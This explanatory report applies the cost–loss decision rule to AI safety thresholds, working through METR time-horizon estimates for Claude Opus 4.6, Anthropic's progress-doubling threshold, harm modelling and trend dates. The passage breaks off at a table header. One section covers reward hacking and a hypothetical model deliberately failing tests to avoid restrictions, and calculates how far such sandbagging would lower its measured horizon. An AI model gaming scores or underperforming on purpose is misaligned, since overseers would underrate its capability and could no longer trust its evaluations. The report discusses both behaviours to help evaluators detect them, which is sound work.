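Understanding a probability also does not guarantee a good decision. In another experiment, participants decided whether to salt roads before a possible frost, knowing the cost of salting and the loss from icy roads. Information about the uncertainty of the temperature forecast raised their profits. Adding the probability of freezing did not raise profits further, even though that probability and the two amounts were, in theory, all they needed to make the best choice.

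### When to act

The calculation that those participants needed is short. Let C be the cost of protection and L the loss that it would prevent. Protection costs C whether or not the flood comes, while doing nothing costs p × L on average. Acting is therefore cheaper on average when

p > C/L

Suppose a flood would cause €1.3 million of damage in the town, and temporary barriers costing €60,000 would prevent €1 million of it. The town should put up the barriers if the probability of a flood is above 6%, which is their cost divided by the damage they would prevent. At 7.6%, they would prevent €76,000 of damage on average, more than they cost. A forecaster who left out the disagreement between the models would report 0.6%, and the town would not put up the barriers.

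Each user has a different ratio. A farmer who can move cattle cheaply should act at a lower probability than a factory that must stop production to protect goods of the same value. Marzocchi and Montanari therefore want scientists to provide the probability and decision-makers to choose the level at which they act. A forecaster who raises the probability to be safe counts the harm of a missed flood twice, because L already includes that harm.

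With bounds of 4 to 14%, the rule may not settle whether to act. If the barriers cost €100,000, the town should put them up when the probability is above 10%, which lies between the bounds. If the town acts on the upper bound, it puts them up. Another common rule is to minimise the largest possible regret, the extra cost compared with the best choice. If the true probability is at the lower bound, putting up the barriers wastes about €62,000 on average. If it is at the upper bound, doing nothing costs about €44,000 more on average than putting them up. To minimise the largest regret, the town should therefore do nothing, so its decision depends on which rule it uses.

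The results under each model help the town decide whether to look for more information before putting up the €60,000 barriers. If one of the five models is right and the town could find out which before deciding, it would put up the barriers only under the two models with the highest estimates, and its average cost would fall from €60,000 to about €25,000. Finding out would therefore be worth up to €35,000, which the town could not calculate from the 7.6% alone.

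The rule compares average costs, so it suits losses that the town can absorb and express in money. A household that a flood would ruin should act at a lower probability. Losses from crossing an AI safety threshold are even harder to express in money. Acting on small probabilities also produces many false alarms. If the town puts up its barriers 13 times, each with a 7.6% chance of flooding, it should expect one flood and 12 false alarms. It will have spent €780,000 to prevent about €1 million of damage.

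## Has an AI system passed a capability threshold?

No instrument measures an AI system's ability directly, so evaluators infer it from how well the system does on a set of test tasks. METR, a non-profit research organisation, expresses the result as a time horizon, which is the length of task that a system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. A task's length is the time a skilled human needs to complete it. METR's published 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, is 11 hours 59 minutes.

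Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any system with a 50% horizon above eight hours, a threshold invented for this example. If the promise refers to METR's published figure, Opus 4.6 has certainly crossed the threshold. If it refers to the horizon that METR would find with unlimited tasks of the same kind and exact human times, the crossing is much less certain. The rest of the example concerns this second event. Because this horizon is an underlying quantity, the calculation needs no term for natural variability.

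### The curve and its two parameters

METR's suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest takes a person one second, and the longest takes between 20 and 30 hours. METR times most tasks by paying skilled professionals to complete them as fast as they can, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If a task has no successful attempt, a researcher usually estimates the time.

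The AI system then attempts each task about six to eight times, and METR scores each attempt as a pass or a fail. It fits a logistic curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a human. The parameter h is the 50% horizon, because the formula gives 50% when t equals h. The slope β determines how fast the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. For each system, METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and fails most likely. Similar tasks form about 80 families, and METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size so that a large family does not dominate the fit.

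The two parameters also give the horizon at any other success rate. For 80% it is

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

For Opus 4.6, the percentages in a note that METR published in March 2026 imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, and therefore a β of about 0.6. The fitted curve then gives these success rates:

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 1 h 10 min | 80% |
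| 8 hours | 56% |
| 11 h 59 min | 50% |
| 30 hours | 37% |

The curve is shallow, which makes it hard to tell whether Opus 4.6 has crossed the eight-hour threshold. It has crossed if it completes more than half of eight-hour tasks, and its fitted success rate is only 6 percentage points above half. METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January, raising the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. Even if those 31 tasks were independent, the standard error of a success rate near 50% would be 9 points. The fit also uses shorter tasks, which reduces the error, but only to the extent that the curve has the right shape.

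In the last row of the table, the curve predicts success more than a third of the time at 30 hours, which is longer than nearly every task in the suite. The data contain no tasks so long that Opus 4.6 almost always fails, so they do little to show how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The horizon therefore has no firm upper limit, and METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

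METR calculates its 95% interval with a hierarchical bootstrap that resamples task families, then tasks, then attempts. More attempts at the same tasks would add little information. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, for example, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The lower bound is a factor of 2.4 below the published value, and the upper bound is a factor of 5.5 above it.

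### Other ways to fit the same results

The bootstrap repeats one analysis on resampled data, so it leaves out errors in the analysis itself. METR found such an error in its software in March 2026. A penalty on β had made every curve slightly too shallow, and removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

In the March note, METR then tests other choices it considers reasonable. The first is the shape of the curve, a source of structural uncertainty. METR tried eleven alternatives to its standard fit, including curves with thicker tails, a Weibull curve, smoothed averages, and a logistic curve with one common slope for all AI systems. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 between reasonable methods. The standard fit is near the top of that range, so the lowest estimates are close to eight hours.

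Much of the variation comes from the easiest tasks. The standard curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but AI systems occasionally fail them. A few such failures make the fitted slope shallower, which raises the 50% horizon. METR demonstrated this by changing every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. Although this made Opus 4.6's record strictly better, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

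To compare the fits, METR left out one task family at a time and used each fit to predict the results on it. The common-slope curve predicted best on both of METR's measures. It puts Opus 4.6 at about 8 hours 20 minutes, judging by the percentages in METR's table. Several other fits, including the standard one, did nearly as well, so the comparison justifies giving the lower value more weight but not discarding the rest.

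METR left one structural alternative for later work, a model that separates a task's difficulty for AI from the time it takes a person. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used such a model to reanalyse the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. The model uses item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty from who gets it right. It also uses a spline, a flexible curve, to convert human time into difficulty for AI.

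On a logarithmic scale of human time, the spline is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Tasks that take humans 2 minutes are therefore about as hard for AI systems as tasks that take 30, and moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one takes much less improvement than moving from 30 minutes to five hours. Fithian's horizons also scored better than the standard ones in cross-validation with proper scoring rules.

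The standard assumption holds fairly well at eight hours. The flat stretch can still affect the answer there, because METR's curve has a single slope for all lengths. The flat stretch should make that slope too shallow overall, which tends to raise the 50% horizon for a strong system.

### Which tasks, and how long they really take

Another reasonable choice is to drop the 34 public tasks, since a developer could have trained on them. This changes the 50% horizon by only 5 to 10% for most systems, but lowers Opus 4.6's by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes.

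Almost all of that drop comes from five machine-learning research tasks that METR took from the RE-Bench benchmark. Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5, on four of them, with the success rate rising from 0 to 100% on one and from 25 to 100% on another. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks. Opus 4.6 also does well on similar optimisation tasks elsewhere. METR therefore suspects that the drop shows how much a handful of tasks can move the result. The bootstrap interval already includes the error if it comes from the sampling of tasks, but not if it is a bias caused by public tasks leaking into training.

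The human times contain measurement error. METR compared repeated attempts at the same task and found that 80% of individual times were within a factor of about three of the task's true length. For researchers' estimates, the factor was about four. Most of the longest tasks have only an estimate, so the error is largest near the eight-hour threshold, where precision matters most. The longest recorded times are also likely to be too high, because overestimating a task's length makes it more likely to rank among the longest.

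To correct for this, METR used SIMEX, which adds extra noise to the human times and then extrapolates the estimate back to zero noise. The correction lowered Opus 4.6's horizon under every curve for which it worked. The approximate values in the table were calculated from METR's percentages.

| Curve | All tasks | All tasks, noise-adjusted | Private tasks, noise-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (METR's standard) | 11 h 59 min | 7 h 38 min | 5 h 20 min |
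| Logistic, success capped at 99.5% | about 11 h | 7 h 04 min | 5 h 09 min |
| Logistic, common slope | about 8 h 20 min | 7 h 51 min | 5 h 36 min |
| Weibull | about 11 h | 6 h 49 min | 5 h 13 min |

The differences between rows are structural, and they nearly disappear once METR adjusts for noise. Most of the apparent disagreement between the curves therefore came from how they react to errors in the human times. The last column reflects both the measurement correction and the choice of tasks, so measurement error alone does not explain the full range of 5 h 09 min to 7 h 51 min.

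METR puts little trust in the exact size of the correction. When it added about as much noise as the data already contain, the 95% range of the effect ran from no change to an increase of 150%. METR therefore cannot rule out a reduction of any size from 0 to 60%. As a simpler check, it capped every human time at eight hours. This lowered recent models' horizons by only 10 to 15% and left some above eight hours, so gross overestimates of the longest tasks do not explain the high values. However, the cap does not correct errors below eight hours, such as a two-hour task recorded as taking six.

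The human times may also be too short. METR leaves out failed human attempts because people often failed for irrelevant reasons, but some failures show that a task takes longer than the successful times suggest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting failed attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47%. An increase of that size would raise the noise-adjusted 7 h 38 min to between 9 h 46 min and 11 h 13 min, undoing most of the reduction.

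In the same analysis, including the random uncertainty in each human time widened the intervals by only 14%. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Such an error would arise if, for example, METR's contractors were consistently slower than the experts the threshold is meant to describe.

METR thinks that reasonable alternative analyses mostly lower the 50% horizons of recent models but keep them inside the published intervals. It considers task selection the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction. METR is right about the width of the interval, but a shift within it can still change the conclusion when the threshold is also inside. For example, moving the centre from 12 hours to 8 can turn a likely crossing into an even chance.

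### Is the horizon above eight hours?

As an illustration, let the 95% interval be a factor of two each way, which METR gives as the typical size for past models. Horizons vary by multiples, so the calculation treats the logarithm of the horizon as normally distributed. Its SD is ln 2 / 1.96, or 0.354, and

P(horizon > 8 h) = Φ(ln(centre / 8) / 0.354)

For the published value, ln(11.98 / 8) is 0.404, or 1.14 SDs, and the probability is 87%. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with a separate SD for each side of the centre (0.45 below and 0.87 above), to match the proportions of Opus 4.6's actual interval.

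| Estimate | Centre | Chance above 8 h, factor of two | Chance above 8 h, actual proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 11 h 59 min | 87% | 82% |
| Common slope | about 8 h 20 min | 55% | 54% |
| Noise-adjusted | 7 h 38 min | 45% | 48% |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | 38% | 45% |
| Private tasks only, noise-adjusted | 5 h 20 min | 13% | 32% |

The wider interval moves every probability towards 50%, as extra spread generally does. It probably overstates the chances in the lower rows. Its upper side is long because the suite lacks very long tasks, which matters less for a system whose horizon is well inside the suite's range.

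Averaging the five rows with equal weights would be a mistake because they are not independent models. All of them use the same AI results and mostly the same human times. If METR is right that the private-task result is mainly chance, giving it its own weight would also count the same sampling error twice, once in the interval and once as disagreement between estimates.

The calculation should include the noise correction, because the interval doesn't account for it. The size of the correction is the main unknown. The chance that the system has crossed the threshold is 87% with no reduction and 7% with a 60% reduction. If every reduction from 0 to 60% is equally likely, the average chance is 52% with the factor-of-two interval and 55% with the actual proportions. The common-slope curve predicts better, which is a reason to go slightly lower, while the failed human attempts are a reason to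 go higher. This evidence supports nothing more precise than "about even", although the published estimate is almost 50% above the threshold.

A developer could avoid the ambiguity by writing the uncertainty into the rule. If the rule required the lower end of the 95% interval to be above eight hours, Opus 4.6 would not count as having crossed, because its interval starts at 5 hours. If only the upper end had to be above eight hours, Opus 4.5 would already have counted, and the developer would have had to act earlier. In a note written before it enlarged the suite, METR gave Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 h 49 min, with an interval of 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min. The method used for the last column turns that estimate into about a 25% chance that Opus 4.5 was above eight hours. A developer whose safeguards cost less than a quarter of the harm they would prevent should have adopted them then.

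Comparing two AI systems is easier than checking one against a threshold in hours. Both systems attempt the same tasks with the same human times, so many of the errors cancel. Even so, METR sees little point in asking whether one system is 10% or 20% ahead of another.

### Weak elicitation, cheating and deliberate failure

The interval describes how a system performed under METR's test conditions. The same model can do better with other tools, instructions or computing budgets, and evaluators use the term "elicitation" for the effort to bring out its full ability. METR tries out a new model on a separate set of practice tasks, chooses the software that gives it tools and manages its work, and fixes failures unrelated to ability. It later checks whether the model had enough tokens, the units of text that it processes. If METR missed a better setup, every attempt would use the worse one, and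 the bootstrap could not detect the resulting loss in performance.

Cheating has the opposite effect. In a reward hack, a system gets a passing score by exploiting the scoring method instead of doing the task. METR searches for such runs automatically and by hand, and several people review the suspicious ones before it finalises the scores. How METR scores these runs can change the horizon a lot because the curve is shallow. With a slope of 0.6, lowering Opus 4.6's success rate on eight-hour tasks from 56% to 46% would reduce its horizon to about 6 hours, while raising the rate to 66% would increase the horizon to about 24 hours.

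A system could also fail on purpose, for instance if it had learned that high scores lead to restrictions. Suppose the fitted curve gives Opus 4.6's true success rates. If it deliberately failed a fifth of the attempts in which it could have succeeded, its observed success rate would drop to 50% on tasks of about 5 hours instead of 12. The bootstrap would treat these failures as real ones, so the evaluator needs other evidence, such as a comparison with the system's results when it has a strong reason to succeed.

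Weak elicitation and deliberate failure are the more dangerous errors for a safety threshold, because both make a system look less capable than it is. A developer who suspects either should treat the "about even" probability above as too low.

### Does the test measure the ability that matters?

A capability threshold usually refers to something a system could do in the world, such as carrying out AI research without supervision. METR's tasks, by contrast, are self-contained and have clear instructions, and software can score them. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that they are too unrealistic to show whether AI could replace skilled workers, and that the human completion times come from a small and biased sample. METR acknowledges much of the first point. Its tasks involve no other people or AI agents, few of them punish mistakes, and AI systems did worse on messier tasks. AI systems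 also performed substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

The horizon also depends on the kind of task. METR found similar horizons for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter ones for operating a computer by sight. If that ratio applied to Opus 4.6, its horizon for such work would be 7 to 18 minutes, and the chance of exceeding eight hours would be practically zero.

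METR broadened its tests in November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present METR's update with new robustness checks, diagnostics for the time horizon, and another modelling method, MCI. They conclude that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review. The longer tasks address the missing upper end of the curve.

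The open-ended tasks test judgment. In one, AI systems designed new evaluations for AI, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In another, systems scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America also reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while those of a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Such ratings don't convert naturally into hours, so a threshold for judgment would need its own scale, and its error would include disagreement between raters.

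Data from inside AI companies give a more direct check on real work. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company estimates how often its agents complete its researchers' own tasks without help:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A logistic curve through the middles of these two bands gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. Two points are very few for a curve, but a horizon above eight hours would require success on well over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI's agents had clearly not crossed the threshold on this work. Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

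In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from such data that test-based horizons badly overstate what AI can do in practice. He estimates the 80% horizon on real tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear or impossible tasks, and about nine minutes at Google. The 80% horizons projected from AI systems' general test scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

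Two differences in measurement probably account for part of this gap. METR's human times come from people new to the task, and Naam accepts that a specialist might be up to ten times as fast. A task that takes METR's contractors eight hours could therefore take an experienced researcher less than one. METR also found that noise in the task lengths makes 80% horizons too short, and OpenAI's task lengths are estimates, which are likely to be noisy too.

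Even if familiarity accounted for a factor of ten, a gap of more than threefold would remain, so the real tasks are probably harder as well. Anyone setting a threshold meant to cover automated AI research should specify the kind of work and whose working time counts. Crossing an eight-hour threshold on METR's suite is a different event from crossing one on OpenAI's research tasks, and the two had very different probabilities in 2026.

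## AI safety thresholds set by pace of progress, harm or date

A time horizon describes what one AI system can do. Some safety thresholds instead concern how fast AI is improving, how much harm it could cause, or when it will reach a given level. To estimate the chance of crossing such a threshold, a forecaster needs a second model that turns test scores into a growth rate, an amount of harm or a date. The second model's errors can be larger than those in the scores.

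### Has AI doubled the pace of progress?

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, includes a threshold for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it. One is for a model to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress, which the policy defines as two years of progress at the baseline pace within one year.

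Anthropic has to compare the current pace of progress with both the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and it must seem likely that progress will accelerate even more if the trend continues.

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to measure the acceleration. Their main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. According to the summary that thezvi quotes, AECI has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

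As an illustration, let the logarithm of the acceleration A be normally distributed. Its SD is (ln 2.8 − ln 1.5) / 3.92, or 0.159, and

P(A > 2) = 1 − Φ(ln(2 / 1.9) / 0.159) ≈ 37%

METR also guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). If the total acceleration is 1.9, AI alone would account for an acceleration of 1.72. For AI alone to double the pace, the total acceleration would have to be above 2.25, which has a probability of 14%. If the distribution is instead centred on 1.72 with the same SD, the probability that AI alone doubles the pace is 17%. Both probabilities are for a stricter condition than the policy's, which is only that AI plausibly causes a substantial part of the doubling.

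The choice of data and trend line matters more than this distinction. Across the alternatives METR tried, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, a wider range than the 95% interval. It was 1.4 when models from all developers were included. METR suggests this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understate its models' ability, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

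dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, proposes another reading of METR's graph, with a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models and a trend 1.63 times as steep as before. Public models alone are compatible with a jump and no change in the trend, but METR's data on unreleased models count against that.

The table applies the same calculation to each reading. METR's overall judgment is about 2, and it says 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising, so the table treats 1.3 to 3 as a 95% range. The other rows use the standard deviation of 0.159, and the last column assumes an AI share of 80%.

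| Reading | Central estimate | Chance that the pace has doubled | Chance that AI alone has doubled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | 2 | 50% | 29% |
| AECI, Anthropic's models | 1.9 | 37% | 14% |
| Jump at Mythos and steeper trend | 1.63 | 10% | 2% |
| AECI, all developers' models | 1.4 | 1% | 0.1% |

The rows use overlapping data, so they should not be averaged as if they were independent models. METR's overall judgment deserves the most weight, because METR had seen most of the other evidence as well as internal data that nobody else outside the company has seen. But METR's baseline is Anthropic's pace from March 2024 to October 2025, and the policy also refers to the fastest extended progress without significant help from AI. If that progress was 10% faster than METR's baseline, the 50% falls to 33% and the 37% to 18%. If AI was already speeding up research during the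 baseline period, the probabilities should be corrected upward instead. A probability somewhat below 50% seems reasonable for the acceleration observed by October.

Readers can recompute the AECI estimate, but they have to take METR's overall judgment on trust because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted in his reply that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details would show other companies how to go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him as saying that many of METR's conclusions match his own and as promising an analysis by the company.

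### What a "not yet" can hide

In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document was less certain. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

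If that estimate had the same SD as the October one, the chance of a true value above 2 was 46%. "Less than 2" correctly described the central estimate, but a reader would hardly have guessed that the odds of a true value above 2 were close to even. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the July models may plausibly have crossed the threshold, although it agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from them was low. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold then.

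On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had published an assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 in which it did not consider that model to have met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because they concern different events. In the filing, Anthropic does not specify which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects or when, so outsiders cannot assign a probability to the event or check it later.

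"Expect" is also ambiguous. It could mean that a doubling is more likely than not, or that the forecast distribution's average is above 2. For a lognormal distribution with a median of 1.9 and an SD of 0.35 on the log scale, the average is 2.02 but the chance of exceeding 2 is only 44%.

### Faster researchers and faster progress

Anthropic's policy distinguishes doubling the pace of AI progress from doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling productivity is much easier. AI progress comes from both computing power and better algorithms, so if only algorithms speed up, they have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, making algorithms improve m times as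 fast takes m² times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty about the acceleration and AI's share of it, Cotra puts m between 2 and 3, which means a four- to ninefold increase in labour.

The model can also be run in reverse, from a speedup in staff's work to the pace of progress. In informal polls in October, Anthropic staff estimated that the company's latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. Taken literally, this would make algorithms improve √12, or 3.5, times as fast. Cotra's figures imply that better algorithms account for half to two thirds of normal progress, so the overall pace would be 2.2 to 2.6 times normal. If staff overestimated the effect by a factor of two, it would be 1.7 to 2.0 times normal. An ordinary survey error could therefore change the conclusion about whether the threshold has been crossed. The calculation also leaves out the growing difficulty of finding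 new ideas, which Cotra thinks raises the labour needed to about ten times the normal amount.

Infobae reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had raised similar objections to an earlier survey when it judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the survey was small and its questions were too coarse.

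Cotra thinks that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. That is a fair reading of METR's central judgment, but the central estimate is about 2, so the probability that Anthropic has crossed is close to 50%.

### From a benchmark score to expected harm

A developer could also set its threshold in terms of harm, such as €50 million a year in damage from cyberattacks carried out with its model. No benchmark measures damage, so an analyst has to connect the score to it through several steps:

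expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × loss per successful attack

Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 attacks a year without the model. Each attack has three steps, with success rates of 20, 50 and 50%, so 5% of attacks succeed. Each successful attack causes €200,000 of damage, for a total of €10 million a year. The evaluator then measures the model's score on a hacking benchmark, and experts estimate what criminals could do with a model that has this score. They expect 1,500 attempts a year and success rates of 30, 60 and 60%. The chance of success rises to 10.8% and the yearly damage to about €32 million.

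| Input | Basis |
|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Measurement, with the usual sampling and elicitation errors |
| Attempts, success and losses without the model | Incident records, which miss attacks that nobody reports |
| Success at each step with the model | Experts' judgment of what the score implies |
| Attempts with the model | Experts' judgment of how criminals will behave |

Only the first two rows contain measurements, and most of the increase from €10 million to €32 million comes from the last two rows. More precise benchmark scores would therefore narrow the result only slightly.

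A Monte Carlo simulation carries the experts' uncertainty through the chain by drawing each input at random many times. Suppose the median is €32 million and the standard deviations on the log scale are 0.4 for attempts, 0.5 for success and 0.6 for losses. The result then depends on whether experts who give a high estimate for one input also give high estimates for the others.

| Relation between the inputs | Average harm | Chance above €50 million | Chance above €200 million |
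|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | €48 million | 31% | 2% |
| Fully dependent | €100 million | 39% | 11% |

An analyst who draws a different expert for each input breaks any link between each expert's answers and gets a result close to the first row. Drawing one expert per run and using all of that expert's answers preserves the link. The developer also has to specify whether the threshold is crossed when average harm exceeds €50 million or when the probability of harm above €50 million reaches a set level. With independent inputs, the average in the table is just below €50 million, but there is almost a one-in-three chance that the harm is above it.

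The simulation includes disagreement about the inputs but not about the form of the risk model. If attackers can try each step twice, the chance of success with the AI model rises from 10.8% to 36%, and the damage rises to €108 million. However, under the same assumption, the damage without the AI model would be about €40 million, four times the recorded amount. When this version is scaled to match the records, the damage with the AI model is €27 million and the chance of more than €50 million is 24%, compared with 31% in the original version. Good records of past incidents can therefore remove much of the structural disagreement.

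An ensemble consists of different models' forecasts of the same quantity. Scenarios such as ransomware, bank fraud and an attack on a power grid are different ways for harm to occur, so adding more of them does not create an ensemble, and their expected harms are summed rather than averaged. If ransomware is expected to cause €32 million of damage and fraud €10 million, the expected total is €42 million. To judge whether the model of a scenario is right, the analyst needs at least two models of that scenario, because differences between scenarios don't show this.

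A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each event has a probability that depends on its direct causes. It can represent the links between inputs and update the inputs' probabilities with test results. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI system can carry out a full attack, and that it would pass a test 90% of the time if it can and 20% of the time if it cannot. A pass raises the probability to 33%, and a pass on a second, independent test raises it to 69%. If both tests have the same fault, such as leaked answers, the second pass leaves the probability near 33%. The network can represent this only if the analyst includes the shared fault.

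A harm threshold also has to state whose activities it covers. If five developers each accept a 1% annual chance of causing a catastrophe, and the risks are independent, the public faces a 4.9% annual chance of at least one.

### When a trend will reach the threshold

Safeguards take time to build, so a developer also needs to know when a model is likely to cross the threshold. The usual method is to fit a curve to past scores and extend it, but several curves can fit the same scores and give very different dates.

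In this example, the 50% time horizon is 12 hours in February 2026, close to METR's published value for Claude Opus 4.6, and the next doubling takes four months. Each later doubling could take the same time as the one before, 10% less, or 10% more.

| Shape of the trend | Horizon of a working month (167 hours) | Horizon of a working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 10% shorter | March 2027 | November 2027 |
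| Constant doubling time | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| Each doubling 10% longer | July 2027 | June 2029 |

The curve shapes give dates about four months apart for a horizon of one working month and 19 months apart for one working year. With shrinking doubling times, the horizon becomes infinite by June 2029, when the slowest curve is only just reaching a working year. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* explains one argument for this shape, which is that a system with the planning and error-correction skills for tasks of several weeks should also manage tasks of several months. This may be true, but a few doublings of noisy data can hardly confirm that each doubling time is 10% shorter than the last.

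Errors in the level of the horizon matter less for the date. If every horizon is too high by a factor of 2.3, the largest shift in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the crossing comes 1.2 doublings later, or about five months with a constant doubling time. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation in the same reanalysis, which would change the date when the horizon reaches a working year by at most three months. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to stronger people, a bias that remains untested.

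Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted curves of several shapes to each of four measures of AI ability and chose between them by testing how well they predicted data left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models. This test is better than judging the fit by eye, but it only covers the period of the data, so a curve that passes can still be wrong about the next three years.

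Different kinds of evidence give a similar range of dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers without AI. Extending the trend in staff's self-reported speed gives mid-2028, while extending the trend in the share of research that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027. Their own model gives a median of February 2027 when they keep only the simulations in which AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026. All these dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development. The methods are not independent, because most use data from Anthropic.

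The February date has a further weakness. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model gave a probability below 4% that AI would cause an acceleration of 1.7 or more by November. Using METR's AECI estimate and assuming an 80% share for AI, the probability that this had happened is about 53%. If it did happen, the model was probably wrong in some way, and the selected futures come from its extreme tail. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault but reached no strong conclusion, so it may also affect the model's predictions for 2027.

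Naam objects to all forecasts that extend test scores, because AI performance on real work lags far behind performance on tests and, in his view, the gap is growing. He found that the horizon for 80% success at OpenAI was 33 times shorter on real work than on tests. If that ratio stayed constant, the horizon on real work would reach any given level about five doublings later than on tests, or 20 months later with a four-month doubling time. If the gap keeps growing, the delay will be longer.

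Whether it is growing depends on the success rate. OpenAI's success rates for two-to-four-hour and four-to-eight-hour tasks in March and October 2026 imply these horizons:

| Horizon on OpenAI's own research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on tests, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. Agents improved most on the longer tasks, which makes the fitted curve shallower and widens the gap between the two horizons. The 80% figures are weak evidence because they come from extrapolating the curve far below two hours. Still, Naam's objection looks strongest for work that has to be reliable. A threshold that counts occasional success, such as a single completed cyberattack, could be crossed much earlier.

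### Acting before the answer is certain

A developer that acts only when it can confirm a crossing will often be late. According to Zinner, Anthropic acknowledges in its filings that it has in the past identified a significant acceleration only after it occurred. A developer can avoid waiting for confirmation by using the cost–loss rule, under which it adopts a safeguard once the probability of a crossing exceeds the safeguard's cost divided by the loss it would prevent.

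Different safeguards can then start at different probabilities. Three estimates of Anthropic's acceleration appeared within about six weeks in the autumn of 2026. According to thezvi, the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 gave at least 1.5, the documentation for a Haiku model gave about 1.7, and METR then estimated 1.9. Infobae attributes the last increase to data on unreleased models.

Suppose closer monitoring costs 2% of the harm it would prevent, and delaying the next model costs 30%. With an SD of 0.159 for all three estimates, and 1.5 taken as a central value, the developer would act as follows:

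| Estimate | Chance that the pace has doubled | Finding from the central estimate | Safeguards under the cost–loss rule |
|---|---|---|---|
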